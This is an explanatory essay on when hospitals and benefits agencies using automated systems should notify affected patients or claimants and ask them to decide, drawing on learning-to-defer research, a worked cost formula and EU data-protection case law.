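# When automated systems should notify the people they affect and ask them to decide: health care and public services

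## What it means to hand an automated decision to the person it affects

Hospitals, insurers and public agencies run software that flags a patient's risk of illness or proposes what a claimant should receive or repay. The institution can accept the output as it is, have a member of staff check it, or tell the affected person and ask for a response. The *affected person* is the patient, claimant or other individual whose care, money or rights the decision concerns. To hand a decision to that person, the institution has to decide separately who gets the case, when they get it, what to ask for, and what happens if no answer comes.

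Two imaginary cases show how different these situations can be. A woman had a chest CT scan four years ago because of a cough. Her lungs were fine and nobody looked at the scan again. This year her hospital runs software over its stored scans, and the software marks calcium in the arteries that feed her heart. The American Heart Association's *Opportunistic Detection of Coronary Artery Calcium on Non-Cardiac Chest Computed Tomography* (2025) describes such calcium as a marker of artery disease that has not yet caused symptoms, and as strongly linked to later cardiovascular events. The meta-analysis *Prevalence and clinical implications of coronary artery calcium scoring* found that radiologists' reports mention it for only about half of the ordinary chest scans that show it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that 19 million such scans are done in the United States each year and that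 approved software can now detect the calcium automatically. Her doctor would probably discuss a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

In the other case, a man worked for the first half of the year, then lost his job and claimed unemployment benefit for the second half. He earned 1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then nothing for 13 (the figures are invented). The benefits agency gets only his yearly total, 13,000, from the tax office. Its system divides this by 26 fortnights to get 500 a fortnight, compares that with the zero he declared while on benefit, and reports that the agency overpaid him for six months. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts in much the same way.

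The hospital has information that the patient lacks, whereas the claimant knows when he worked and the agency has only guessed.

### Who receives the case

*Deferral* means that a system passes a case to a human instead of deciding it. The idea grew out of machine-learning research on abstention. In selective prediction, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it, a model returns a prediction only when it is confident enough, and otherwise returns a rejection symbol. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) points out that selective classification does not assume an expert is available to take the rejected cases. Learning to defer adds an expert, or several. In the version that *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) describes, a routing rule assigns each case to the model or to one of several experts, and the system uses the answer from whichever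 was chosen.

This framework treats the expert as another predictor and adds up the expert's mistakes so that it can compare the expert with the model. This works for a radiologist reading an image. It works less well for the claimant, who has a financial stake in his answer, and it doesn't work for a patient's preference, because there is no correct label for how much a person dreads surgery. *Deferral to the affected person*, in which the system hands the case to the person the decision is about, therefore uses the term "deferral" but only part of the theory.

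A system can also defer to a *professional reviewer*, the clinician or caseworker who checks or makes the decision on the institution's behalf, or to both the reviewer and the affected person in sequence. When it defers to both, the order matters. With the calcium scan, it makes sense for a radiologist to look first, because the patient cannot read a CT image and a false alarm would frighten them needlessly. With the overpayment, it makes sense to contact the claimant first, because the caseworker's file shows the same yearly total that the system used, and she cannot check the result until he sends his payslips.

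The "human in the loop" is usually a professional. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual definitions: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and intervenes on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A patient could fit these definitions, but *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) requires a human *expert* who reviews, validates or overrides the output. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, finds that research on human control usually focuses on the professional who uses the system and neglects the person being judged. Even protective designs leave that person out. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes software for ranking households that need humanitarian aid, which may queue households for human review but may never reject one. The reviewer judges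 each case and can veto, while the household has no part in the decision.

How much a reviewer catches depends on their working conditions. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a Dutch tool that advises caseworkers on benefit claims. According to the public algorithm register, the caseworker has the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation noted that the register could not show the conditions facing caseworkers, who may be short of time and may have to justify in writing any departure from Avola's recommendation. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which government records are out of date, the caseworker misses the error, and an eligible person gets nothing. The claimant would probably have spotted the error at once.

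*AI and Human Oversight* describes patients' contribution as mainly psychological rather than a matter of knowledge. That seems right for reading the image but wrong for much of the surrounding information, such as whether the woman already takes a statin from another clinic, or stopped one years ago because of muscle pain.

### Notice, request and silence

A *notice* tells a person that an institution used an automated system, what the system found, or what the institution will decide. A *request* is the part of the notice that asks the person for a fact, a preference, consent or an objection. When a notice contains no request, as is true of many, the institution informs the person without deferring to them.

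Every request has a *default on silence*, which is what the system does if the person does not reply. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human on the loop as someone who can prevent, change or override a decision that the process would otherwise produce by default. A claimant is in that position if the agency writes to him that it will recover the money unless he replies. If the agency writes instead that it will do nothing until it hears from him, his answer is part of the decision itself. A claimant who has moved house and never opens the letter would lose money only in the first case.

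If the patient doesn't answer the letter about her calcium scan, the natural default is not to start treatment, since nobody should end up on a drug by failing to reply. But this leaves her risk untreated, so a hospital that takes the finding seriously would try to reach her again.

### Four moments for asking

An institution can ask the affected person to decide at four points. In the table, a *risk flag* is a system's output indicating that a person probably has a condition, an error in their record or a high chance of a bad outcome.

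| Moment | Artery calcium | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Before using automation on the person | The hospital asks whether it may run software over her old scans | The agency explains, when he claims, that it will match his declarations against tax data, and asks whether he objects |
| Before a decision takes effect | The hospital plans a heart clinic appointment and gives her time to decline | The agency sets out the supposed debt and asks for payslips before collecting |
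| When a risk flag opens a choice | Her doctor tells her about the calcium and she decides about a statin | The system spots a mismatch and he can choose to amend his declaration |
| After a decision | She asks for a second opinion on the prescription | He appeals against the debt |

In principle, people have the widest choice when they are asked before any automation runs. Focus-group participants in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* wanted to hear about AI before clinicians used it on them, and one wanted time to think it over before seeing the doctor. But patients can easily be asked in a stack of registration forms. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes such "front-door consent" as a contract that patients rarely read and whose only alternative is to go without care at that clinic. The question also comes too early for most people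 to have anything to say, because neither the woman nor the man yet knows what the software will report.

When a person is asked just before a decision takes effect, they know exactly what they are responding to, and the institution has nothing to reverse if they object. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) discusses a related idea, Almada's "contestability by design", which means building systems so that people can challenge them as a preventive measure, instead of relying only on later reviews. A risk flag differs because there may be no decision pending. The woman had nothing to decide until the software marked the calcium, and the flag created her choice and possibly her worry.

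An *appeal* is a challenge made after the decision, and the affected person has to start it. The claimant must find out that a decision exists, work out its basis and find the right office, perhaps while the agency is already taking instalments. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, argues that people need information about both the decision and the process behind it to contest it meaningfully.

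### Four things to ask for

An answer that supplies a *fact the system lacks* can be right or wrong, and somebody can check it. In the overpayment case, the missing fact is which fortnights he earned the money in. The agency has to name the record in doubt, explain what proof it accepts, and run the calculation again with his answer. If he earned 1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and nothing in the rest, the overpayment disappears. If he doesn't reply, his silence is poor evidence that the average was correct, because it doesn't show when he worked.

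A *preference* can't be checked against a record. *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of breast cancer screening. Several AI systems produce a continuous score for the likelihood of cancer, and someone has to choose the score above which the clinic recalls a woman, typically for a biopsy. Lowering this threshold produces more false alarms but fewer missed cancers, and which error is worse depends partly on the woman. Under a built-in threshold of 70%, the commentary's illustrative figure, a woman with a score of, say, 60% would not be recalled, even if she would accept almost any number of biopsies to avoid missing a tumour.

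Birch and colleagues propose a questionnaire before the scan, modelled on those that investors fill in about financial risk. The answers could go to a clinician who also sees the raw probability, or into the software, which would tailor its recommendation for a clinician to accept or overturn. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), a news article on the proposal, gives 90% as a possible threshold for someone averse to treatment, with a lower one for someone who most fears a missed cancer. Birch and colleagues say more research is needed on how to word the questions without steering the answers, explain over-diagnosis (finding a disease that would never have done harm), let a person depart from her usual attitude on the day, and set a sensible default threshold for people who have no view or prefer not to share it.

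*Consent* is permission, and asking for it makes sense only if the institution would act on a refusal. Suppose the hospital wants to send the woman's old scan to an outside company whose software will read it. The hospital has to ask her first and describe what the company will do with the scan. If sending it really depends on her permission, the hospital has to treat silence as refusal. The phrase "consent for medical AI" combines three issues that *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* separates: consent to the treatment itself, whether the AI's part in producing advice is material to that consent, and the lawful processing of health data. Agreement on one does not settle the others. Hospitals also do not always ask. According to *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study in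 Northern Ireland, patient information from the National Health Service (NHS) treats consent to AI in care as implied.

An *objection* is a claim that the institution is wrong to proceed as it does. The claimant may accept every figure on file and still argue that nobody can infer fortnightly earnings from a yearly total. An online form with only a box for corrected income leaves no room for that argument. The claimant needs a reasoned reply from someone with the authority to set the method aside. In medicine, *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that the strength of a patient's objection to a clinician's use of large language models depends on the interest behind it: data going to an outside vendor, thin human oversight, past discrimination, or a model that nobody has validated on similar patients. It finds a general right to forbid tools that clinicians use to think harder to defend.

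### Disclosing use and disclosing a finding

*Disclosing use* means telling someone that software played a part in their case. *Disclosing a finding* means telling them what the software reported about them. Either can happen without the other. A doctor can tell the woman about her calcium without mentioning software, and a clinic can put up a poster about the software in the waiting room without telling her about the calcium.

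In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of US adults said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them about AI in their care. For the analysis of scans, 81% wanted to know; for booking appointments, 56% did. While 16% reported that a provider had ever used AI in their care, 46% were not sure. Medicine has no settled practice of telling patients, though. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) quotes Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, and colleagues as saying that clinicians don't usually discuss automatic heart-trace readers or rule-based risk scores with patients, though these also affect treatment. Mello's group proposes two tests for disclosure, which the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises as the risk of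 physical harm from the tool and how far patients can act on what they learn.

The two disclosures differ in what the patient can do in response. A woman who learns of calcium in her arteries can see a doctor, start a drug or decline one. If she learns only that software read her scan, she might ask for a human reading, but often she could not get one. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, openly accepts this limit. It proposes that clinicians acknowledge AI's part whenever that part is meaningful, without giving patients a veto or a human-only alternative. Such a notice can be defended as a matter of respect, but it does not ask the patient to decide anything.

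A line on a website about automated data matching is nearly useless to the claimant. He needs to know what the agency found and that it based the finding on assumed earnings of 500 in fortnights when he had no job. Then he knows which documents to look for.

### Reasons for asking and reasons against

The reasons for asking the person affected are partly about what they know, as with the payslips, and partly about what they value, as with the screening threshold. People seem to care about both. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) gave 777 US participants scenarios about medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences or mortgages. Participants preferred human to automated decisions in three of the four scenarios, and they valued human judgment of context and of things that are hard to quantify. This is indirect support at best, because the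 scenarios were hypothetical and the humans deciding in them were not the people affected. Autonomy is a further reason to ask, even where the person's answer would not improve the outcome. In Pew's survey, 63% of respondents wanted more say over AI in their care, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Asking can also correct errors before they do damage, but only if the person can recognise them, as the claimant can with a wrong income figure and the patient cannot with a white speck on a scan mistaken for calcium.

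A competing concern is *administrative burden*, the time, learning, money and stress that a procedure imposes on the people who go through it. Physicians in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* feared that compulsory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to administrative work, and a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should then seek permission for each type of suture. One letter takes little effort to read, but people who receive one for every algorithm an institution uses learn to throw them away.

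Notifying people can make them anxious, but that is not a clear-cut argument against telling them. *Patient portals and radiology reports* quotes British Columbia's health ministry, which accepts that releasing some imaging results will make patients anxious but adds that waiting for an unknown result does too. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* describes a survey of people with incidentally found lung nodules, in which those whom no clinician had promptly notified reported more distress. This finding is weak, because only about 6% of the people in the wider study responded, and it bears more on how soon people should be told, and by whom, than on whether to tell them.

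Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues that if a system is too unreliable to use safely, the hospital should restrict it or leave it unused. Asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from hospitals, regulators and developers. This seems right about disclosure of use and consent to risk, but it does not apply to asking a patient for her preference about a statin, where there is no safety failure to hide. The overpayment case raises a similar problem, because an agency that asks the claimant to disprove a debt gives him a job that may properly belong to the agency.

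People also differ in how well they can reply. Ji writes that disadvantaged people have less room to experiment, fewer trusted guides and less familiarity with institutions, and face harsher consequences when something goes wrong. If a debt stands whenever someone doesn't reply, uncorrected errors will tend to collect among people who never received the letter, could not understand it or were afraid to answer. An agency that counts those unanswered letters as confirmed debts will also underestimate how often its system is wrong.

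## How to decide whether asking is worth it

A letter to a claimant costs money and takes time, and many people never answer, so an agency can't sensibly send one about every result its software produces and needs a rule for choosing the cases. Machine-learning researchers have worked for years on the similar problem of when a model should hand a case to a human expert. Their method is better suited to asking a radiologist than a patient, but a rule for asking patients and claimants can use much of it.

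### Learning to defer

In the oldest version, a model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for a refusal, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that a fixed penalty ignores whoever has to deal with the refused case. They gave the example of a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, those patients are better off with the unsure model. Their method, learning to defer, takes the recipient's strengths and weaknesses into account. They tested it on simulated decision-makers, because data on real ones was hard to get, and found that it made the whole system more accurate and less biased, even when the simulated human was inconsistent or prejudiced.

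Mozannar and Sontag turned the idea into a precise rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Their system has a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which sends a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. In an invented example, if the classifier is 80% sure that an X-ray shows pneumonia and the radiologist gets 85% of similar X-rays right, the radiologist reads it. If the designer subtracts 10 percentage points from the radiologist's accuracy to account for her time, she would have to be right at least 90% of the time to get the case.

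To learn this rule, the system needs records of past cases that include both the true answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the answers the model can give, and during training they reward the model for choosing it on cases the expert got right. They train the classifier together with the rejector, which decides when to defer, so that a simple classifier can concentrate on the cases the expert gets wrong.

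*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) applied the idea to medical screening with a system called CoDoC. Hospitals usually can't retrain the diagnostic software they buy, so CoDoC doesn't change it and learns only when to rely on its score. For each past case, CoDoC needs the software's score, the clinicians' conclusion, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. It uses these to estimate at which scores clinicians do better than the software, and it refers cases with those scores to clinicians. It smooths the estimates because confirmed cancers are rare, with only 243 among the 12,169 cases in the British training set.

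The team then tested CoDoC on scans from 25,856 women. British screening normally uses two readers, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC could hand cases to that process, the combination found 71.0% of cancers, against 67.6% for the readers alone. It correctly cleared 95.1% of women without cancer, against 96.1%, a drop within the margin the researchers had set in advance. In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC reduced false positives for three of five commercial tools. For the other two, the researchers showed that no rule based on the tools' confidence scores could have helped significantly. These tests all used stored scans and clinicians' existing readings. Clinicians might read scans differently if they knew the software was sending them only the difficult cases.

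Researchers have since been relaxing the assumptions. The standard method treats the expert's ability as fixed, while *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose ability changes. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that earlier theory generally assumes the experts' answers and costs are available for training, and studies how to learn when collecting them uses up a budget. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists work on experts absent from the training data and on groups of experts that vary over time. Some risks remain, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) names over-reliance on imperfect experts, unequal errors between groups of people, and unclear accountability.

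### Where the method breaks down for patients and claimants

A benefits agency that wanted to train a rejector to choose between the agency's debt calculation and a claimant's account of his earnings would need to know how often the claimant had been right before. A radiologist has a record of thousands of scans, but a claimant may get only one debt letter in his life. Madras and colleagues suggested pooling decisions from many people, on the grounds that people tend to make similar mistakes. The agency could do this by checking a few hundred claimants' replies against payroll records. At best, it would learn how often similar claimants are right on average.

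The method also assumes that the expert answers. Once the rejector sends a case to the expert, the theory scores the expert's prediction, but a person who never opens the letter gives no prediction to score.

Preferences are harder still because they have no correct label, so there is no success rate for the classifier to beat. Later regret is a poor substitute. A woman who declines a statin and then has a heart attack may regret a choice that was reasonable when she made it, and most women who made the same choice will never have reason to think about it again.

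Madras and colleagues wanted the model to defer to the doctor less often where the doctor was biased against a group, which protects the group. Applying the same logic to claimants would be unfair. An agency would stop asking people whose past replies had been poor, such as those with little English or no payslips, even though their records may well contain the most errors. The agency would do better to change how it asks them, perhaps by telephoning.

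### A formula for asking

The formula below replaces one person's track record with averages for a group. An institution that is about to act on a system's output should ask the affected person first if

q × [p × s × L − (1 − p) × e × M] > c

In the worked example, the agency's system proposes to recover 1,000 from a claimant. All the figures are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
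| q | *Reply rate*, the share of people asked who answer within the time allowed | 0.4 |
| p | Chance that the proposed action is wrong | 8%, then 2% |
| s | Chance that a reply corrects a wrong action | 0.7 |
| L | Loss if the error stands | 4,000 |
| e | Chance that a reply spoils a right action | 0.02 |
| M | Loss from spoiling it | 1,000 |
| c | Cost of asking, delay included | 25 |

L is bigger than the debt because a man who pays 1,000 he doesn't owe may also fall behind on his rent, borrow at a bad rate and spend months getting the money back. M is the 1,000 that the agency loses if it drops a genuine debt because of a mistaken or dishonest reply.

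At p = 8%, correcting wrong decisions is worth 0.08 × 0.7 × 4,000 = 224 per reply, and spoiling right ones costs 0.92 × 0.02 × 1,000, or about 18. The net gain is about 206 per reply. Only four people in ten reply, so the expected gain per letter is about 82. That is above 25, so the agency should ask. At p = 2%, the same calculation gives about 15, which is below 25, so the letter isn't worth sending.

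The break-even value of p is (c/q + e × M) / (s × L + e × M), or about 2.9% here. If only one person in ten replies, the break-even value rises to about 9.6%, and the agency should no longer ask about the debt with an 8% chance of being wrong. But an agency that sends baffling letters will get few replies and can then use that as an excuse not to send them. Before accepting a low q as a reason for not asking, somebody should find out whether a clearer letter or a phone call would raise it.

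L depends on whose losses the agency counts. If it counts the 1,000 debt but not the rent arrears or the worry, L falls to 1,000 and the gain at p = 8% drops to about 15. The agency would decide not to ask, even though the evidence is the same.

The value of p is the hardest to estimate accurately. A model's confidence score may be far from its real error rate, and complaint counts leave out people who paid a mistaken debt without disputing it. The agency can instead take a random sample of proposed debts, check each one fully and count the mistakes. It also needs to measure the costs in c, as a later section explains.

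Because the formula adds up gains and losses across people, a large enough saving for the agency can outweigh a serious wrong to a few claimants, however accurately both are measured. Where a claimant has a right to be heard, the agency must ask them regardless of the result.

### What AI agents add to the rule

Decision theorists have used this kind of reasoning since the 1960s under the name *value of information*. A piece of information is worth however much it improves the decision you make with it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied this idea to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks such as booking a flight. A user who asks for a flight to London has probably not mentioned a budget or layover preferences, so the agent has to either guess them or interrupt the user to ask.

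In one method, the agent estimates how likely each possible user intention is and finds the best action given those estimates. For each question it could ask, it simulates the possible answers, updates its estimates for each one, and calculates how much better its final choice would be on average. It then subtracts a penalty for asking. If the best question still has a positive value, the agent asks it and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts. The method therefore accounts for the stakes as well as the uncertainty. In the tests, a correct guess in an animal-guessing game earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10, so the same uncertainty justified more questions about the diagnosis.

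Dong and colleagues compared this method with agents that asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until they were confident enough. Across guessing, diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping tasks, their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one set of tests, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 when the penalty per question was 0.05. It lost 1.38 to 2.28 when the penalty was 0.10, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored zero. With accurate probabilities, it should have done at least as well on average as an agent that never asked, so some of its estimates were probably off. The paper reports that the models' probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals. An agency that guesses p can expect similar problems.

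The paper states other limits. The agent chose from predefined questions and actions, and each extra question carried the same penalty, though people may mind a fifth interruption more than the first. Dong and colleagues also say that users should be able to decline a question. A bigger difference from the benefits agency is that the modeled user always gives one of a fixed list of answers, which amounts to setting q at 1. That is reasonable for someone who asked for a flight and is waiting at the screen, but the claimant didn't start the exchange and may not know it is happening.

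In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed agents that choose between staying quiet, asking, offering help and acting. They assign a value to waiting, because an agent may learn something in the meantime. For example, if the tax office will send the agency a claimant's fortnightly earnings next month, the agency may be able to settle the matter without contacting the claimant. They also warn that accuracy on recorded data does not by itself predict benefit in real use, which is a reason to try a request on some real cases before extending it to everyone.

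Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, prove that advice can make a professional reviewer's final decision worse if it arrives before the reviewer has collected facts that take time or money to gather. In their example, a treatment helps severely ill patients a great deal, helps low-risk patients a little, and harms a group who should never have it. A doctor without advice would order tests. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip them, even though they would have led to better treatment. In their model this can't happen when there are only two possibilities, such as a debt that is either right or wrong, but it can happen with three. The patient with calcium faces three, because a statin might help her a lot, help her a little, or bring back the muscle pain that made her stop taking one years ago. A doctor who opens the software's recommendation first may never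 ask about the muscle pain.

The model assumes a decision-maker who weighs evidence perfectly, so it leaves out people who trust software too much. It still gives clinicians a good reason to collect the patient's facts before opening the recommendation. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, used a similar order in a small pilot. Their language model reads medical reports, classifies the clear ones and passes uncertain ones to a person, along with reasons for and against a diagnosis. Twenty researchers with biomedical backgrounds judged the 30 spinal reports the language model rated least certain. They saw its reasoning only after giving an answer that differed from its classification.

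### What to do when nobody answers

The formula assumes that asking leaves the people who never reply exactly where they would have been without a letter. Often it doesn't. A caseworker may treat silence as confirmation and stop looking at the file, or the letter may start a deadline after which the claimant can no longer dispute the debt. To allow for this, let H be the average harm that asking does to someone who never replies. The agency should then ask if

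q × [p × s × L − (1 − p) × e × M] − (1 − q) × H > c

With the earlier figures and p = 8%, asking stops being worthwhile once H exceeds about 95. That is small compared with a debt of 1,000, and a late-reply penalty could easily push H above it.

H depends mostly on what the agency does when people don't reply. Suppose 8% of these people's debts are wrong. If the agency collects anyway, the expected loss is 0.08 × 4,000 = 320 per person. If it drops every unanswered case, the expected loss is 0.92 × 1,000 = 920. With losses of 4,000 and 1,000, dropping is better than collecting only when more than one in five of these people has a wrong debt. The agency could also have a caseworker get the fortnightly pay records from the employer. If that costs 150 and settles the question, it is better than collecting or dropping. The letter still saves money, because the caseworker has to do this only for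 the people who didn't reply.

The comparison depends on the error rate among people who don't reply, which may differ from the average. Suppose 5% of debts are wrong among people who reply and 10% among people who don't. The overall rate is still 8%, but the gain from replies falls from about 82 per letter to about 48, because the people who reply are less likely to have a wrong debt. The agency can only learn the error rate among people who don't reply by fully checking a sample of their cases. How claimants have replied in practice is covered in a later section.

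These calculations suit a request for a fact but not a request for consent, because permission is something a person gives and an institution can't estimate it from behaviour. Tang and colleagues' model of agents therefore includes a record of permissions that changes only when the person verifiably consents, widens or narrows the scope, or withdraws. Accepting an earlier suggestion or ignoring a message doesn't change the record. For the same reason, a hospital that asks to send out a patient's old scan has to treat silence as refusal, however confident it is that she wouldn't mind.

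For everything else, a sensible starting point is the default that is easiest to undo. The agency can still collect a real debt after waiting a month, whereas if it takes the money and the debt turns out to be false, it can repay him but can't undo an eviction. Waiting isn't always safe, though. If a payment that a claimant lives on will stop unless he confirms his address, the option that is easier to undo is to keep paying him while somebody tries to reach him.

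### When the person's values set the threshold

In the debt example the claimant and the agency agree, at least in principle, on what a mistake is, but in breast screening the patient may weigh mistakes differently from whoever set the software's threshold. A clinic should recall a woman if the chance that she has cancer, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the chance that she is healthy, multiplied by the harm of a needless recall. This means recalling her when her chance of cancer is above F / (F + B), where F is the harm of a needless recall and B is the harm of a missed cancer. If she thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless recall, her threshold is 5%. If she thinks it is four times as bad, her threshold is 20%.

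The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her colleagues propose a pre-scan questionnaire meant to show how a patient weighs false alarms against missed cancers. In one sample statement in Stanford HAI's article, the patient accepts possible complications from surgery on a harmless tumour if that makes a missed cancer less likely. The article gives 80% as an example of a built-in threshold and 90% as the threshold for a treatment-averse patient. By the calculation above, these imply that a false alarm is four and nine times as bad as a missed cancer, respectively. Hardly any patient would agree with that, so it is safest to read the numbers as showing which way the threshold should move. Creel and her colleagues prefer to give the doctor both the recommendation and the probability to weigh with the patient's wishes. Focus groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected approaches that left the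 doctor out.

Getting reliable numbers from patients is difficult. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard methods. The simplest is a rating scale. In a time trade-off, people say how many years in good health they would accept in place of a longer time in poor health. In the standard gamble, they choose between living for some years in poor health and taking a risk that leads either to the same number of years in good health or to death. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference. Someone who is indifferent at a 95% chance of good health values the poorer state at 0.95.

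Yu and colleagues note that interviewing each patient takes a lot of time and that the answers vary with the wording and the setting. Researchers therefore often use average values from population surveys, which may not match the individual patient's. Yu and colleagues give the example of a healthy 14-year-old boy who is short for his age, where an average would not represent the view of the doctor, the boy or the insurer. The doctor might doubt that two years of daily hormone injections are justified, while the boy thinks even two extra centimetres are worth it, and his insurer may hold a third view.

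Creel's proposal asks people once, in advance. The alternative is to ask case by case, when a result comes in. Suppose that patients' thresholds run from 5% to 20%, and that 40 of every 1,000 women screened have scores in that range (these figures are also invented). The answer can change what the clinic does only for those 40. A ten-minute survey of all 1,000 would take about 167 hours of patients' time, while a half-hour conversation with each of the 40 would take 20. The conversations would also be about a result the woman actually has, whereas the survey asks women to imagine a worry they may never have had.

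But in screening, asking case by case gives away the result. A clinic can't ask a woman whether she wants to hear about a 7% chance of cancer without telling her that she may have it. If she would have preferred to hear only about serious suspicions, asking her has already gone against that wish. A survey beforehand can respect it and causes no delay when the result arrives. Surveys make most sense where people face the same kind of choice repeatedly, as in regular screening, and can change their answers. For a one-time choice that the person can discuss without harm, such as whether to take a statin, waiting to ask until the result arrives seems better.

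### When to skip the question or put it to someone else

In an emergency, the delay makes up most of c. If a hospital's software suspects sepsis and waiting a day for a reply would do 500 worth of expected harm, c rises from 25 to 525 and the break-even p rises from about 2.9% to about 47%. The hospital should treat the patient and explain afterwards. The delay rules out a letter, but a nurse should still ask a conscious patient about allergies, which takes a few seconds.

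Sometimes no answer could change the outcome, as when a statute fixes the rate of a benefit or a hospital intends to use its scheduling software whatever patients say. Then s is zero and the formula gives a loss, because people spend time on replies that achieve nothing. The institution may still owe them a notice, but it should leave out the question. An agency can also make s zero by giving nobody the authority to act on the replies. It needs to fix that before it sends out a form.

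Some people can't make the decision themselves, for example because of advanced dementia. Kerr and Gruben (2019), in *AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers*, describe the traditional arrangement, in which a substitute makes the person's health decisions. The substitute may be someone the patient appointed, a spouse, an adult child or, if there is no one else, a person chosen by a court. The substitute has to follow the wishes the patient expressed while still able to decide. If none are on record, the substitute follows the patient's known values and beliefs or, if those are unknown too, the patient's best interests. So a hospital that writes to the daughter of a patient with dementia about a statin should ask what her mother would have wanted. Her mother's answer to an earlier preference survey would be useful evidence, which is another reason to keep and date such answers.

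Kerr and Gruben also report a movement towards *supported decision-making*, in which patients keep legal responsibility for their choices and get help from people they trust, often family and friends who know their history and how they communicate. The movement arose partly because professionals may wrongly presume, from stereotypes about age or disability, that someone can't decide. An automated system should therefore let people name a supporter who gets a copy of the request, and should never treat an unanswered letter as a sign of incapacity.

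The most contentious exception is an investigation that would fail if the person were notified. Someone who claims benefits under a dozen stolen identities will empty the accounts as soon as a letter arrives. In the formula, both e and M are then large. If e is 0.3 and M is 10,000, replies do far more harm than good even when p is 8%. But the agency supplies these figures itself and may be inclined to see fraud everywhere. An income mismatch like the one in the overpayment case doesn't justify withholding notice, because the agency already holds the tax record and the claimant can't destroy it. When an agency has grounds to withhold notice, it should have someone outside the investigation check the evidence, and it should tell the person before it collects any money.

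## What the law requires people to be told and asked

Courts and legislatures have given people rights that can require an agency to send a claimant a letter even when it calculates that the letter isn't worth sending. Some of these rights come from data protection and AI laws of the past ten years, and others from much older rules about what a government must do before it takes something away from someone. The newer laws mostly require institutions to tell people that software is involved, explain results, and review disputed decisions. An institution can do all of that without asking the affected person anything before it decides. The duty to ask first comes mainly from the older rules.

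### When a decision counts as automated

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has been a model for many of the newer laws. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit clearly has such an effect. But the word "solely" excludes many decisions. If a caseworker reads the file and makes up her own mind, neither Article 22 nor the information duties tied to it apply.

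This gives institutions a reason to put an employee at the end of an automated process, and courts have had to decide how much that person must do. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a lender turned down a loan applicant after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Under SCHUFA's argument, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

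By the same reasoning, a risk flag that caseworkers nearly always follow may itself be the decision, even if a person signs the letter. The ruling dealt with a score passed from one company to another, so it less clearly applies within a single agency. But European data protection regulators had already advised in 2018 that an institution can't avoid Article 22 with a token human sign-off, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result.

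Dutch courts have considered this point in a case involving the ride-hailing company Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in several of these decisions was little more than symbolic, so the drivers were entitled to information about how the decisions were made.

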